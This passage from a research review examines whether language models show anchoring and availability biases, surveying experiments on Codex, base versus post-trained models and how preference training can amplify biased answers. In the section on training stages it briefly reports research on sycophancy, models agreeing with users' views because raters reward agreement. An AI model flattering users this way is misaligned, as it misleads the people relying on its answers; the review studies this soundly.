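The models did better with their own prior beliefs. For initial probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent, the log-odds changed by about the same amount on average regardless of the starting point, as Bayes' rule requires. The models' main error was giving too much weight to poor sources. This is strong evidence that these two models are biased, but both are far smaller than the models in Jhang's table, which largely ignored random numbers.

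Other experiments found that models give their own beliefs too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested how models respond when a tool or user suggests an answer. On arithmetic, the weight that nine models gave their earlier beliefs ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, where a Bayesian reasoner's weight would be 1.

Suppose a model favours 127 over 137 by 100 to 1, and a calculator's report is evidence for 137 by 20 to 1. The model should still favour 127 by 5 to 1. But if its original preference is given a weight of 0.4, that 100 to 1 lead shrinks to about 6 to 1, and the report puts 137 ahead by about 3 to 1. Kawada and Kellis's result may differ from Guo and colleagues' partly because Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities of answers directly, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the models had reasoned.

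Kawada and Kellis also found a case that no assumption about the source can justify. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when solving the problem.

Measuring how much a model knows is difficult too, because the same estimate can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. Suppose half of a coin's tosses so far were heads, and 12 of the next 16 are heads. A Bayesian observer who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should raise the estimated chance of heads to 65 per cent if there were 8 earlier tosses, but only to 55 per cent if there were 64. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such cases to measure how many new tosses carried the same weight as a model's existing belief. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a written summary of earlier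 tosses carried the same weight as a few dozen new ones, whether it reported 8 tosses or 64.

Larger models were no more accurate on this measure. Nine models with up to 397 billion parameters gave a summary of 64 tosses as much weight as 9 to 151 new tosses, depending on the model. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67, close to the correct 64. A fair test of anchoring would therefore need to measure how firmly a model holds its estimate before the anchor appears, for example by checking how far evidence of known strength moves it.

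## Do language models treat what is common in their training text as likely?

Language models often favour an answer that resembles common training text, even when the prompt calls for a different one. It is much less clear whether they overestimate how often heavily reported events happen, which is the error that availability causes in people. Most experiments on the subject did not measure this error.

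### Two counterparts of availability

A language model could get its "easily remembered" examples from its training text or from the prompt. In a *training-frequency effect*, the model favours an answer because that answer, or text like it, appeared often in training. In a *prompt-example effect*, it favours an answer because the prompt contains an example of it. A model that overrates the danger of flying because it trained on thousands of crash reports shows a training-frequency effect. If it raises its estimate after reading about one crash in the prompt, that is a prompt-example effect, much as a driver may think an accident more likely just after passing an overturned car.

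In people, the feeling that something is easy to recall seems to matter in its own right. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1991 study in which both that feeling and the content people recalled influenced their judgements. A standard language model does much the same computation for each token whether the answer is famous or obscure, so it has no effort or delay to notice. Frequent training text and examples in the prompt both change its output probabilities directly, without requiring a feeling of ease.

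*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats training frequency as a prior, a starting probability that the prompt then has to overcome. The prior π for a pairing of subject and task is the subject's share of the training text multiplied by the share of its appearances that involve that task. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between a common answer and the one the user requested:

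$$\frac{P(\text{common} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{requested} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{\pi(\text{common})}{\pi(\text{requested})} \times \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{common})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{requested})}$$

If the common answer appeared 20 times as often in training as the requested one, and the prompt fits the requested answer 10 times better, the common answer is still twice as likely. That is sensible if the request is garbled, because the user may well have meant the common answer. A clear request should count for far more than 10 to 1, and a model that still gives the common answer has made a mistake.

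### Codex and the commoner program

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, looked for this mistake in Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote programs from descriptions. Programmers often change each number before combining the results, as when they calculate a distance by squaring two lengths and adding the squares. Jones and Steinhardt expected Codex to use this order even when the prompt asked for the reverse, which can give a different result. For the inputs 3 and 4, adding the squares gives 25, while squaring the sum gives 49.

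The test covered all 12 combinations of three ways to combine numbers (sum, difference and product) with four ways to change one (square, cube, quadruple and square root). Codex wrote a correct program 50 per cent of the time for the usual order and 17 per cent for the reverse. When reversing the order led to an error, Codex wrote the program for the usual order 75 per cent of the time.

These percentages come from very few programs. If there was one prompt per combination, Codex got six right in the usual order and two in the reverse, and the 75 per cent is probably three programs out of four. Jones and Steinhardt also always used Codex's most probable next token, so a slight preference for the usual program would produce the same output as an overwhelming one.

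The cause is uncertain too. Jones and Steinhardt conjectured that the usual order is more common on GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied Codex's training programs, but they did not count how often each order appears there. The function's name may also be the cause. In their published example, Codex called its function `square_sum`, which could describe either order, and then added the squares. Elsewhere in the study, they asked for simple functions with misleading names, such as a function called `product_plus_2` that should add its inputs. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 4 per cent, and between 52 and 80 per cent of the programs did what the name suggested. Codex may therefore have followed the ambiguous name it had just written. Repeating the test with a neutral name such as `f` would help to show whether the name matters.

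The experiment is good evidence that Codex's errors had a pattern, but weaker evidence that training frequency caused it. It also provides little evidence about current models, which are far better at writing code.

### Measuring frequency in the training text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues later pursued the same idea in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), which Jhang cites. They argued that the task of predicting text continues to shape what language models do. Testing this properly requires some measure of how often a model saw a given kind of text. Exact counts don't work for long passages, because almost any passage is close to unique after the first few tokens.

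*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) estimates, for each passage, how many passages with similar meanings were in the training data of a small base model, OLMo-2 1B. It then compares that model's predictions with those of a larger base model, OLMo-2 13B. Among passages with the same estimated frequency, the small model did worse on those with more plausible continuations. It also did well on some rare passages, where its predictions closely matched the larger model's.

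How often a model has seen something therefore only partly explains its errors. A model may need few examples to complete a sentence with one sensible ending, but it needs more to answer a question with many possible answers. However, the comparison can miss errors that both models share, because it treats the larger model's predictions as correct even though that model also learned from text. If newspapers led both models to overrate the same danger, the method would count the small model's prediction as accurate.

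### Examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt also strongly affected what Codex wrote. Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated function in front of each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The function's body was a single useless line, such as an instruction to do nothing. Codex repeated the line in 81 per cent of its answers, averaged over five such lines, compared with 4.5 per cent without the extra function. Its accuracy fell from 33 per cent to between 2 and 11 per cent, depending on the line.

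Another test used functions that began correctly and then went wrong. When the prompt included at least one line of the right solution, Codex used the faulty loop from the function in 32 to 61 per cent of its programs. It often did not copy the whole function but mixed parts of it into its own answer. These are clear mistakes, because neither kind of function gave Codex a reason to write the wrong program.

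An example of a real event is harder to dismiss. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, includes an availability test that uses such examples. In one prompt, the model plays a marketing manager at CleanWave, and another company in the industry plans to launch eco-friendly cleaning products. The model estimates the launch's chance of success on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. A second version adds that GreenLife Products recently launched a similar line successfully and increased its market share by 25 per cent.

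The score is the change in the estimate, divided by the larger of the two estimates:

$$m = \frac{a_{\text{example}} - a_{\text{plain}}}{\max(a_{\text{example}},\ a_{\text{plain}})}$$

A positive score means the example raised the estimate. The division makes the same change count for more when the estimates are low. If the answers are entered as percentages, a rise from 50 to 60 scores 0.17, a rise from 10 to 20 scores 0.50, and a rise from 0 to 10 scores the maximum of 1.

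Malberg and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases and let them reason before choosing an answer. GPT-4o scored 0.13 for availability and 0.60 for anchoring. Across all 20 models, anchoring averaged 0.39. The list of biases appears to be in descending order of this average, with availability 17th. If so, availability averaged no more than the bias in tenth place, which averaged 0.24. Recent examples therefore seem to have moved these models less than anchors did.

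### Is a recent example evidence?

GreenLife's success is some evidence that a similar product will sell. The more earlier launches a forecaster knows of, the less this success should change their estimate. The table shows a case in which half of the comparable earlier launches succeeded and the forecaster gives the new success the same weight as each of them.

| Comparable launches already known | Estimate before | Estimate after one more success | Score |
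|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 50% | 57% | 0.13 |
| 40 | 50% | 51% | 0.02 |

GPT-4o's average of 0.13 would be right for a forecaster who knew of six comparable launches but too high for one who knew of forty. Malberg and colleagues did not measure how much information each model had about the industry, so a positive score can't show whether the model's response was too strong.

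How the example was chosen also matters. A launch that was picked at random and turned out to be a success is some evidence of how often launches succeed, while one picked because it succeeded shows only that some do. The model can't tell from the prompt how the example was chosen.

A stricter test would include the full record in both versions of the prompt. Both could say that 40 companies launched such products and 20 succeeded, and one could add that GreenLife was among the 20 and describe its success. That description adds almost nothing to the count, so a model that raised its estimate after reading it would be giving a vivid case too much weight. The test could also be run with a vivid description of a failure, to check whether the estimate falls.

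Jones and Steinhardt's anchoring test on GPT-3 has a related problem. They told the model, for example, that the Mississippi is more than 1,000 miles long and then asked for its length. The statement is true, so it should raise any estimate below 1,000 miles. For 14 questions with bounds 50 per cent above and below the true value, 12 of the 28 answers moved towards the bound, 3 moved away, 4 stayed the same and 9 were gibberish. The answers tended to move towards the bound, but some of that movement may have been justified.

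### What CogBias adds

The *CogBias* benchmark reuses the tests from Malberg and colleagues, including the prompts with recent examples, on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. But it gives no score for availability and lists the heuristic among the biases it did not cover. It reports only the average shift in each model's estimates across all 30 biases, which was −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points respectively. The individual tests should move answers in different directions, so these averages could be consistent with a positive availability effect, a negative one or none.

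The accuracy score *CogBias* uses in these tests would also be unsuitable for availability, because it counts an answer as accurate if it matches the model's answer to the plain version of the prompt. A model that reads about GreenLife and sensibly raises its estimate would therefore be marked wrong, while one that ignores relevant news would be marked accurate.

In another part of the study, Huang, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence about availability to their prompts, saying that vivid or recent events are easier to recall. They followed it with either a remark that such events often feel more frequent than they are or a warning that ease of recall is an unreliable guide. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which wording the prompt contained, with 98.2 per cent accuracy. This shows that the models represented the two wordings differently. It doesn't show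 that they judge frequency by ease of recall, because their task was to compare answers from two AI systems and involved no frequency estimates.

### The fan effect

Experiments on recall from the prompt resemble availability in people more closely. In the human fan effect, the more facts someone has learned about a person or place, the longer they take to recognise or reject any one of them. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, looked for a similar effect in language models, measuring the probability of an answer instead of the time taken.

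In one experiment, researchers gave six language models a list of half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. They then compared the probabilities of the words "present" and "absent" with human ratings of how typical each bird is (a robin is more typical than a penguin). Two of the models, Mistral and SOLAR, showed a clear effect. When they correctly favoured "absent" for a missing bird, they gave that answer a lower probability if the bird was typical. Birds that were on the list produced no such effect, perhaps because the models could find them in the prompt.

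In another experiment, Mistral and SOLAR read 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", in which each person and place appeared up to three times. Both models were less sure that a pairing was absent when its person appeared in more sentences. Results differed for places, with SOLAR becoming more sure that a pairing was absent as its place appeared more often.

The study by Roberts and colleagues is modest evidence that familiarity affects models' confidence about what is in a prompt. The researchers note that the effect may be weak, and they don't know whether it makes models fail at recall, for example by treating familiar things as having been on the list when they weren't. They also left out answers with low probabilities, using cut-offs they chose from the results, which could make the pattern look tidier than it is. Since the models never estimated how often anything happens,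 the study can't show that they have the availability heuristic.

### Three errors that are easy to confuse

Discussions of training frequency often merge three errors:

- *Poor recall of rare facts.* The model gets a fact wrong because it rarely or never saw it in training.
- *Preference for common wordings.* The model writes a familiar phrase or program where a less familiar one would be correct.
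- *Misjudged frequency.* The model overestimates how often something happens because people write about it so much.

Of these errors, only misjudging frequency matches the availability heuristic in people. A model could make either of the other two without relying on that heuristic. For example, it might not know how many people die of a rare disease, but be as likely to guess too low as too high.

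The Codex experiment fits a preference for common wordings, with the reservations above. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) gives more recent evidence of a similar tendency, although it concerns related words more than frequent ones. It tested whether models assign lower probabilities to impossible events than to possible but unusual ones. They did so unreliably when the impossible event was described in related words and the possible one was not. One such pair is "the baker swallowed the oven", which is impossible but has a bakery theme, and "the baker swallowed the stamp", which is possible but odd. Larger models did little better on such comparisons, and some models got worse during training.

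Evidence that models misjudge frequency is less direct. It starts with *reporting bias*, people's tendency to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that plane crashes get far more mentions in the news than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this bias is why models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Unlikely events get so much coverage that a model may predict them as readily as ordinary ones.

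Language models do more than reproduce how often their training text mentions things. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models estimated the frequency of common but rarely mentioned things better than raw text counts did. But the models overestimated very rare things even more than the counts did.

Research on colour shows that larger models can be less affected by what people leave out of text. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, so text is a poor guide to the colours of ordinary objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that PaLM and GPT-3, two of the largest models of the time, identified typical colours much better than smaller models and came closer to human judgements. This is good evidence that a model can learn what is usual from text that mentions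 exceptions disproportionately often. Colours may be an easy case, though, because a model can also learn them from dictionaries, children's books and descriptions of similar objects.

Much of this research relies on the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text, which differs from an estimate of how often an event happens. Someone guessing tomorrow's headline would be right to choose a plane crash over a safe landing, and could still know that nearly all planes land safely. Likewise, a language model that assigns a higher probability to text about crashes is predicting text as it was trained to. It makes an availability error only if it also overestimates how common crashes are when asked.

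The evidence that models prefer familiar text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misjudge frequency. Poor recall of rare facts is plausible and fits part of the OLMo-2 evidence, but those results also show that the quality of a prediction depends on more than rarity. On misjudged frequency, the studies show a likely source of error in the training text and some distorted probabilities in older models. None of them shows that a current model, when asked how often an event happens, overestimates the rate because the event is often in the news.

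### A test with over-reported events

Causes of death would make good test material because official registers count deaths independently of how many articles people write about them. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) points out that an earlier test of colour knowledge, by contrast, took its correct answers from Wikipedia, so they shared the reporting bias of the models' training text.

Researchers also know fairly well which causes of death are over-reported. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes a study of two American newspapers from 1975, which under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) found that films greatly over-represent suicide, and accidents to a lesser degree, compared with American mortality statistics for 2021.

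*Judged frequency of lethal events*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, reports two kinds of error in people's answers to such questions. People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and they exaggerate particular causes compared with others that are equally frequent. Overestimating rare causes is weak evidence of availability, since anyone who is unsure and guesses a middling number will overestimate them too. The test should therefore compare causes that kill similar numbers of people but receive very different amounts of coverage.

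With enough causes, a researcher could separate the two influences by fitting

$$\ln(\text{estimate}_i) = \alpha + \beta \ln(\text{deaths}_i) + \gamma \ln(\text{mentions}_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where *mentions* is the number of times cause *i* appears in the training text and *ε* is the remaining error. If *β* is below 1, the model compresses the range, as people do. If *γ* is above 0, it gives higher estimates for causes with more coverage, even when the number of deaths is the same. With a *γ* of 0.1, a cause with 100 times the mentions would get an estimate about 58 per cent higher.

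The researcher would need a model with searchable training text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) makes a similar three-way comparison. It compares how often diseases are linked to demographic groups in common training datasets with GPT-4's output and with the diseases' actual prevalence in those groups in the United States. But developers rarely disclose their training data, so these datasets may differ from what a particular model was trained on. An open model such as OLMo 2 would avoid this problem.

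Two more short questions would help distinguish the three errors. Suppose two causes each kill 20,000 people a year, but one gets far more coverage. The researcher asks for both numbers, then asks which cause kills more people and, in a separate conversation, which kills fewer.

| Error | Estimates of deaths | "Which kills more?" | "Which kills fewer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recall of rare facts | Near 20,000 for the well-covered cause, scattered widely for the other | Either | Either |
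| Preference for common wordings | Familiar round numbers for both | Well-covered cause | Well-covered cause |
| Misjudged frequency | Higher for the well-covered cause | Well-covered cause | Other cause |

A model that is only biased toward the more familiar name will give that name in answer to both questions, which is inconsistent. Its answers will be consistent if it instead relies on a wrong estimate of the frequencies.

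Death figures for one region, age group and year would suit this test better than national totals, which a model may have memorised from the official tables. The figures should be public but seldom quoted. Each question should also come in several wordings, with the order of the two causes reversed in half of them.

The result could also depend on how the researcher obtains the estimates. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared models' probabilities with US Census data. Probabilities taken from multiple-choice answers were often badly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the outcomes occurred. Base models were too uncertain and instruction-tuned models too confident. The instruction-tuned models were much better calibrated when asked to state a probability. If coverage raised the multiple-choice probabilities but not the stated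 estimates, the error might come from how the researcher read the answer rather than from what the model had learned about causes of death.

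## Do the effects come from human text or from later training?

Anchoring seems to start in pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text, because base models' estimates already shift towards irrelevant numbers. Later training changes the effect but isn't needed to produce it. This doesn't settle whether models inherited anchoring from people, since text without biased judgements could also teach a model to rely on numbers in its prompt. There is much less evidence on availability.

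Researchers often assume that models inherit cognitive biases from their training text. Huang and colleagues describe the biases this way when they introduce SynAnchors, and Owusu and Feldman write much the same about human-generated data. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) state that models tend to adopt human biases during pretraining. They cite *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which did not vary how the models were trained.

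### Four possible sources

The usual explanation is that models pick up these biases by learning to predict text that contains them. Their training text includes valuations that stayed too close to an asking price and guesses that stayed too close to someone else's.

Contamination could also be the source, because models may have learned from published descriptions how participants are supposed to answer.

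Another possibility involves nobody's bias. Numbers in a document tend to recur, so a news report that gives a bridge's budget as £2 million will probably give a final cost of a similar size. Suppose that a share *q* of the numbers a model meets before a quantity refer to that same quantity, and that the rest are unrelated. If the model can't tell which kind it has met, and would otherwise estimate *m*, the average of its predictions after seeing the number *a* should be

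$$\hat{x} = q\,a + (1 - q)\,m$$

The model's anchoring index is then *q*. If *q* is 0.36, the model would match the human result in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, even if every number in its training text were accurate.

Post-training is the other possible source of the effects. Human raters may prefer answers that agree with the user, and a model trained on their ratings might treat a number in the question as the user's opinion. Raters can also be anchored themselves.

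| Source | Base models | New questions | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored judgements in text | Anchor | Anchor, if the model learned a general habit | Anchor less if the text had no such judgements |
| Descriptions of experiments | Anchor, mainly on famous questions | Little effect, unless the model learned the general pattern | Anchor less if the text had no such descriptions |
| Reuse of numbers from context | Anchor | Anchor, most where the model knows least | Still anchor without anchored judgements in the text |
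| Rewards for agreement | Little or no effect | Anchor, most when the number looks like the user's view | Change with the ratings |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The tests on invented quantities count against simple recall of published results, but they fit the others about equally well.

### Base models already anchor

Owusu and Feldman's comparison of training stages is the most direct evidence on anchoring. In their base models, nearly all shifts were towards the slot machine's number. Rewards for agreement can't explain this, because base models haven't been trained with them and a slot machine has no opinion to agree with. However, recent base models may have been trained on chatbot conversations from the web, so post-training may have influenced them indirectly.

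If post-training were a major cause of anchoring, the later models should have followed the anchor more consistently. In the Llama family, where all three versions come from the same base model, they did not:

| Llama version | Shifts towards low anchors | Shifts towards high anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 92% | 92% |
| Instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 84% |

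The Qwen family is harder to interpret, because the distilled version comes from a base model that specialises in mathematics.

Post-training did strengthen the link between certainty and resistance to anchors. In base models, when certainty was one standard deviation higher, the share of probability that the anchor moved was only 0.012 lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.54). The drop was 0.072 larger in instruction-tuned models and 0.054 larger in distilled ones, so a confident answer was a better sign of stability after post-training.

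That doesn't necessarily mean post-training taught the models to resist anchors when they are sure. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models may express confidence on different scales, which would hide the link when their results are pooled. Their evidence for this, the separate regressions for each model, is weak.

### What instruction tuning adds

An earlier study seemed to point to later training as the cause of cognitive biases. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with versions that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers. One of the GPT-3 versions had also learned from human feedback. Anchoring and availability were not among the biases they tested, which were:

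- the *decoy effect*, where adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between two others
- the *certainty effect*, a preference for a guaranteed prize over a risky one that is worth more on average
- *belief bias*, judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable

The score is the share of answers that fit the bias when the prompt is designed to elicit it, minus the share when it isn't. For the certainty effect, the score rose from 0.00 in the original GPT-3 to 0.67 in text-davinci-003, and from 0.03 in Mistral to 0.29 in Mistral-Instruct. Belief bias rose in all three model families, while results for the decoy effect were mixed.

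A base model can score low on bias without having sound judgement. The original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option in the decoy test, whatever it was. Belief bias also rose with accuracy across the GPT-3 versions, perhaps because a model has to partly follow an argument before its beliefs can interfere.

One result suggests that a base model can have a bias that the test does not detect. When Itzhak and colleagues added a few unrelated example choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. Because the examples alone had this effect, instruction tuning may have revealed an existing bias by teaching the model the format of the task. However, the other base models' scores stayed low, and Itzhak and colleagues left open where the bias comes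 from.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, returned to the question with a better design, which they call cross-tuning. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instruction data, Flan and Tulu-2. Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks, and Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants. If biases come from instruction data, models trained on the same set should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

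They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models, which they tested for 32 biases, including anchoring and availability. Thirty of the tests came from Malberg and colleagues. In the anchoring test, the model plays a manager who decides what percentage of a resource to allocate, with or without a preceding question such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" A positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans.

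| Base model and data | Anchoring, three runs | Average | Availability, three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10, 0.29, 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14, 0.00, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 | −0.05, 0.02, 0.00 | −0.01 |
| T5, Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.05, 0.05, −0.03 | 0.02 |

Anchoring varied with the base model but not with the instruction data. The six T5 models averaged 0.17 and the six OLMo models 0.06, while the average was about 0.12 with either set of data. The gap between the base models is only about twice its standard error, though. T5 trained on Tulu-2 scored nearly 0.3 in two runs and about zero in the third, so a single run could have led a researcher to conclude either that it anchors or that it doesn't.

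The availability scores are less clear-cut. OLMo averaged 0.13 and T5 0.01, so the base model mattered here too. But OLMo's average fell from 0.19 to 0.06 when Flan replaced Tulu-2, a change as large as the gap between the base models. The test also measures only the effect of a recent example in the prompt, so it can't show whether pretraining made the models overrate events that are often in the news.

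Itzhak and colleagues compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point and measuring how well the points grouped by base model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, and where 1 means perfect separation. Grouping by base model gave 0.104 and by instruction data 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore had more influence than instruction data, but the groups overlapped heavily and neither factor came close to determining a model's biases.

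The training method may have favoured this result. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues left the base models' original weights unchanged and trained a smaller set of added weights, which could preserve more of the base model's behaviour. To address this concern, they also tested six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral made by other groups, and these also grouped mainly by base model.

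A more serious limitation is that OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, and any of these differences could explain why T5 models anchored more. The study is decent evidence that much of a model's pattern of biases is in place before instruction tuning, but it can't show that biased human writing caused that pattern.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

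Cross-tuning used only example answers, so it did not test the stage where models learn from ratings. Horter and colleagues show that biased ratings can have a drastic effect at that stage. In the standard method, a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which of two answers a rater will choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If raters choose the biased answer three times out of four, its score has to be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get the highest score it can. Always giving the biased answer earns the highest score, so the model can end up giving it almost every time, even though raters chose it in only 75 per cent of cases.

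Horter and colleagues took the test questions from Malberg and colleagues, left out those on stereotyping, and labelled the biased answer as preferred in three-quarters of the training pairs. A Mistral model chose the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training and 1.8 per cent afterwards. When the labels were split evenly, it chose the unbiased answer 47.9 per cent of the time after training.

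Giving less weight to preference pairs whose preferred answer another language model flagged as possibly biased prevented most of the damage. The trained model then chose the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time. But the method barely helped with kinds of bias that the judging model could not recognise.

These results pool 29 biases, and the labels were simulated. Few of the requests that real raters see involve an anchor, and nobody has measured how often raters prefer an anchored estimate. The experiment shows that preference training could create a bias like anchoring, but Owusu and Feldman's base models showed anchoring without that training.

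Researchers also disagree about the origin of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an analysis of one company's preference data found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after preference training. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of open models, concluded that preference training plays only a secondary role. One earlier study found sycophancy in base models, while another did not find it in OpenAI's base models.

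To test whether rewards for agreement contribute to anchoring, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version two prompts with the same number, one attributing it to a slot machine and the other to the user's guess. If the rewards contribute, post-training should increase the effect of the user's guess much more than the effect of the slot machine's number.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested how open models, including Olmo 3, chose between gambles at several stages of training. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were more consistent and came closer to maximising their expected winnings. Neither the preference stage nor reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method that produces most reasoning models, had a systematic effect on these choices. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise earlier, when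 developers train the models on example answers. Their study did not include anchoring.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases, including anchoring and availability, with five questions on each. Two of its comparisons were between a reasoning model and a separately trained counterpart. Over all six biases, the average size of the shifts was 0.026 larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, and 0.015 larger in the reasoning version of Qwen3 than in the ordinary one. Neither difference was statistically reliable, so there is no sign that training for reasoning made these models less biased.

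Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. The seven models showed no availability bias, and all of them leaned the opposite way from humans on the other four, including framing and loss aversion. If models simply absorbed human biases from text, more of the six should have appeared. But all seven models had been through post-training, which may have reversed some biases that the base models had.

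### Are base models more like people?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, suggest that base models capture human heuristics and that reasoning training then overwrites them. They gave models transcripts of psychology experiments with more than 200,000 participants and measured the probability the models assigned to each person's actual responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family they grew with each generation.

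This seems to contradict *Instructed to Bias*, where post-training made models more like people. The prompts may explain the difference. Binz and colleagues supplied the whole session, including the instructions and the participant's earlier responses, so a base model could predict what kind of answer came next. Itzhak and colleagues mostly asked a single question followed by the word "Answer:", which gave a base model much less context.

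Base models don't always predict people better, either. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models usually did better in single-round games, by about four to one, and in choices between lotteries, by about two to one. An anchoring question is also a single judgement with no history, so the base models' advantage in games with several rounds may not carry over to it. Neither study reports separate results for anchoring, and predicting how people answer is a different task from giving one's own best estimate.

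### What would show inheritance

Even if a model's answers matched people's perfectly, that would not show that the model got its bias from people. Search programs that stop early also show anchoring, though they were not trained on any text. People and models may also both rely on a number in a question because such numbers are usually relevant.

The most direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one on text with the anchored judgements removed and the other on text with as many randomly chosen passages containing numbers removed. If the first model anchored less than the second on new questions, people's biased judgements would be part of the cause. If both anchored equally, the reuse of numbers would be the better explanation. Each version would need several training runs, given how much T5's scores varied between seeds.

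Anchored judgements are hard to identify in training text, because a text usually includes someone's estimate but not the number they saw beforehand, and a valuation close to the asking price may be sound. Adding such judgements would be easier than removing them. Researchers could write passages in which fictional people estimate invented quantities after seeing a random number, with an anchoring index of 0 in one version, 0.3 in another and 0.6 in a third, and train a model on each version. If the models' own indices on unrelated subjects rose with the index in the passages, that would show that models can learn anchoring from human examples, though not that ordinary text contains enough of them.

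Itzhak and colleagues suggest two other approaches: tracking bias scores during pretraining, and tracing biased answers back to the training examples that most influenced them. If anchoring appeared at the same point in training as a general ability to copy from the prompt, that would support the view that anchoring comes from reusing numbers in the prompt.

Researchers could use models trained only on old text to test whether published descriptions of the experiments matter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, and Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, reports on another, a 13-billion-parameter model called Talkie. Both models' training texts predate the 1974 experiment but contain plenty of human judgements and recurring numbers. If such a model anchored as strongly as a modern one of similar ability, descriptions of the experiments could not be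 the main cause. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. A version without conversational training would be the safest choice, in case that training used modern text.

For availability, the equivalent experiment would change how much coverage an event gets. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with most reports of plane crashes removed but official statistics kept. If the second model gave lower estimates of how many people die in crashes, the amount of coverage would be the cause.

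## What counts as the most likely output, and does the choice remove the bias?

A language model's "most likely" answer could mean the answer people would probably give, the answer that is probably true, or the string with the highest probability in the model's output distribution. If people anchor, an anchor should change the answer they would give, but it should not change which answer is true. The rule for turning the distribution into one answer can hide or exaggerate an anchoring effect, but no rule can reliably undo it, because the anchor has already changed the distribution.

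### Predicting people or predicting the truth

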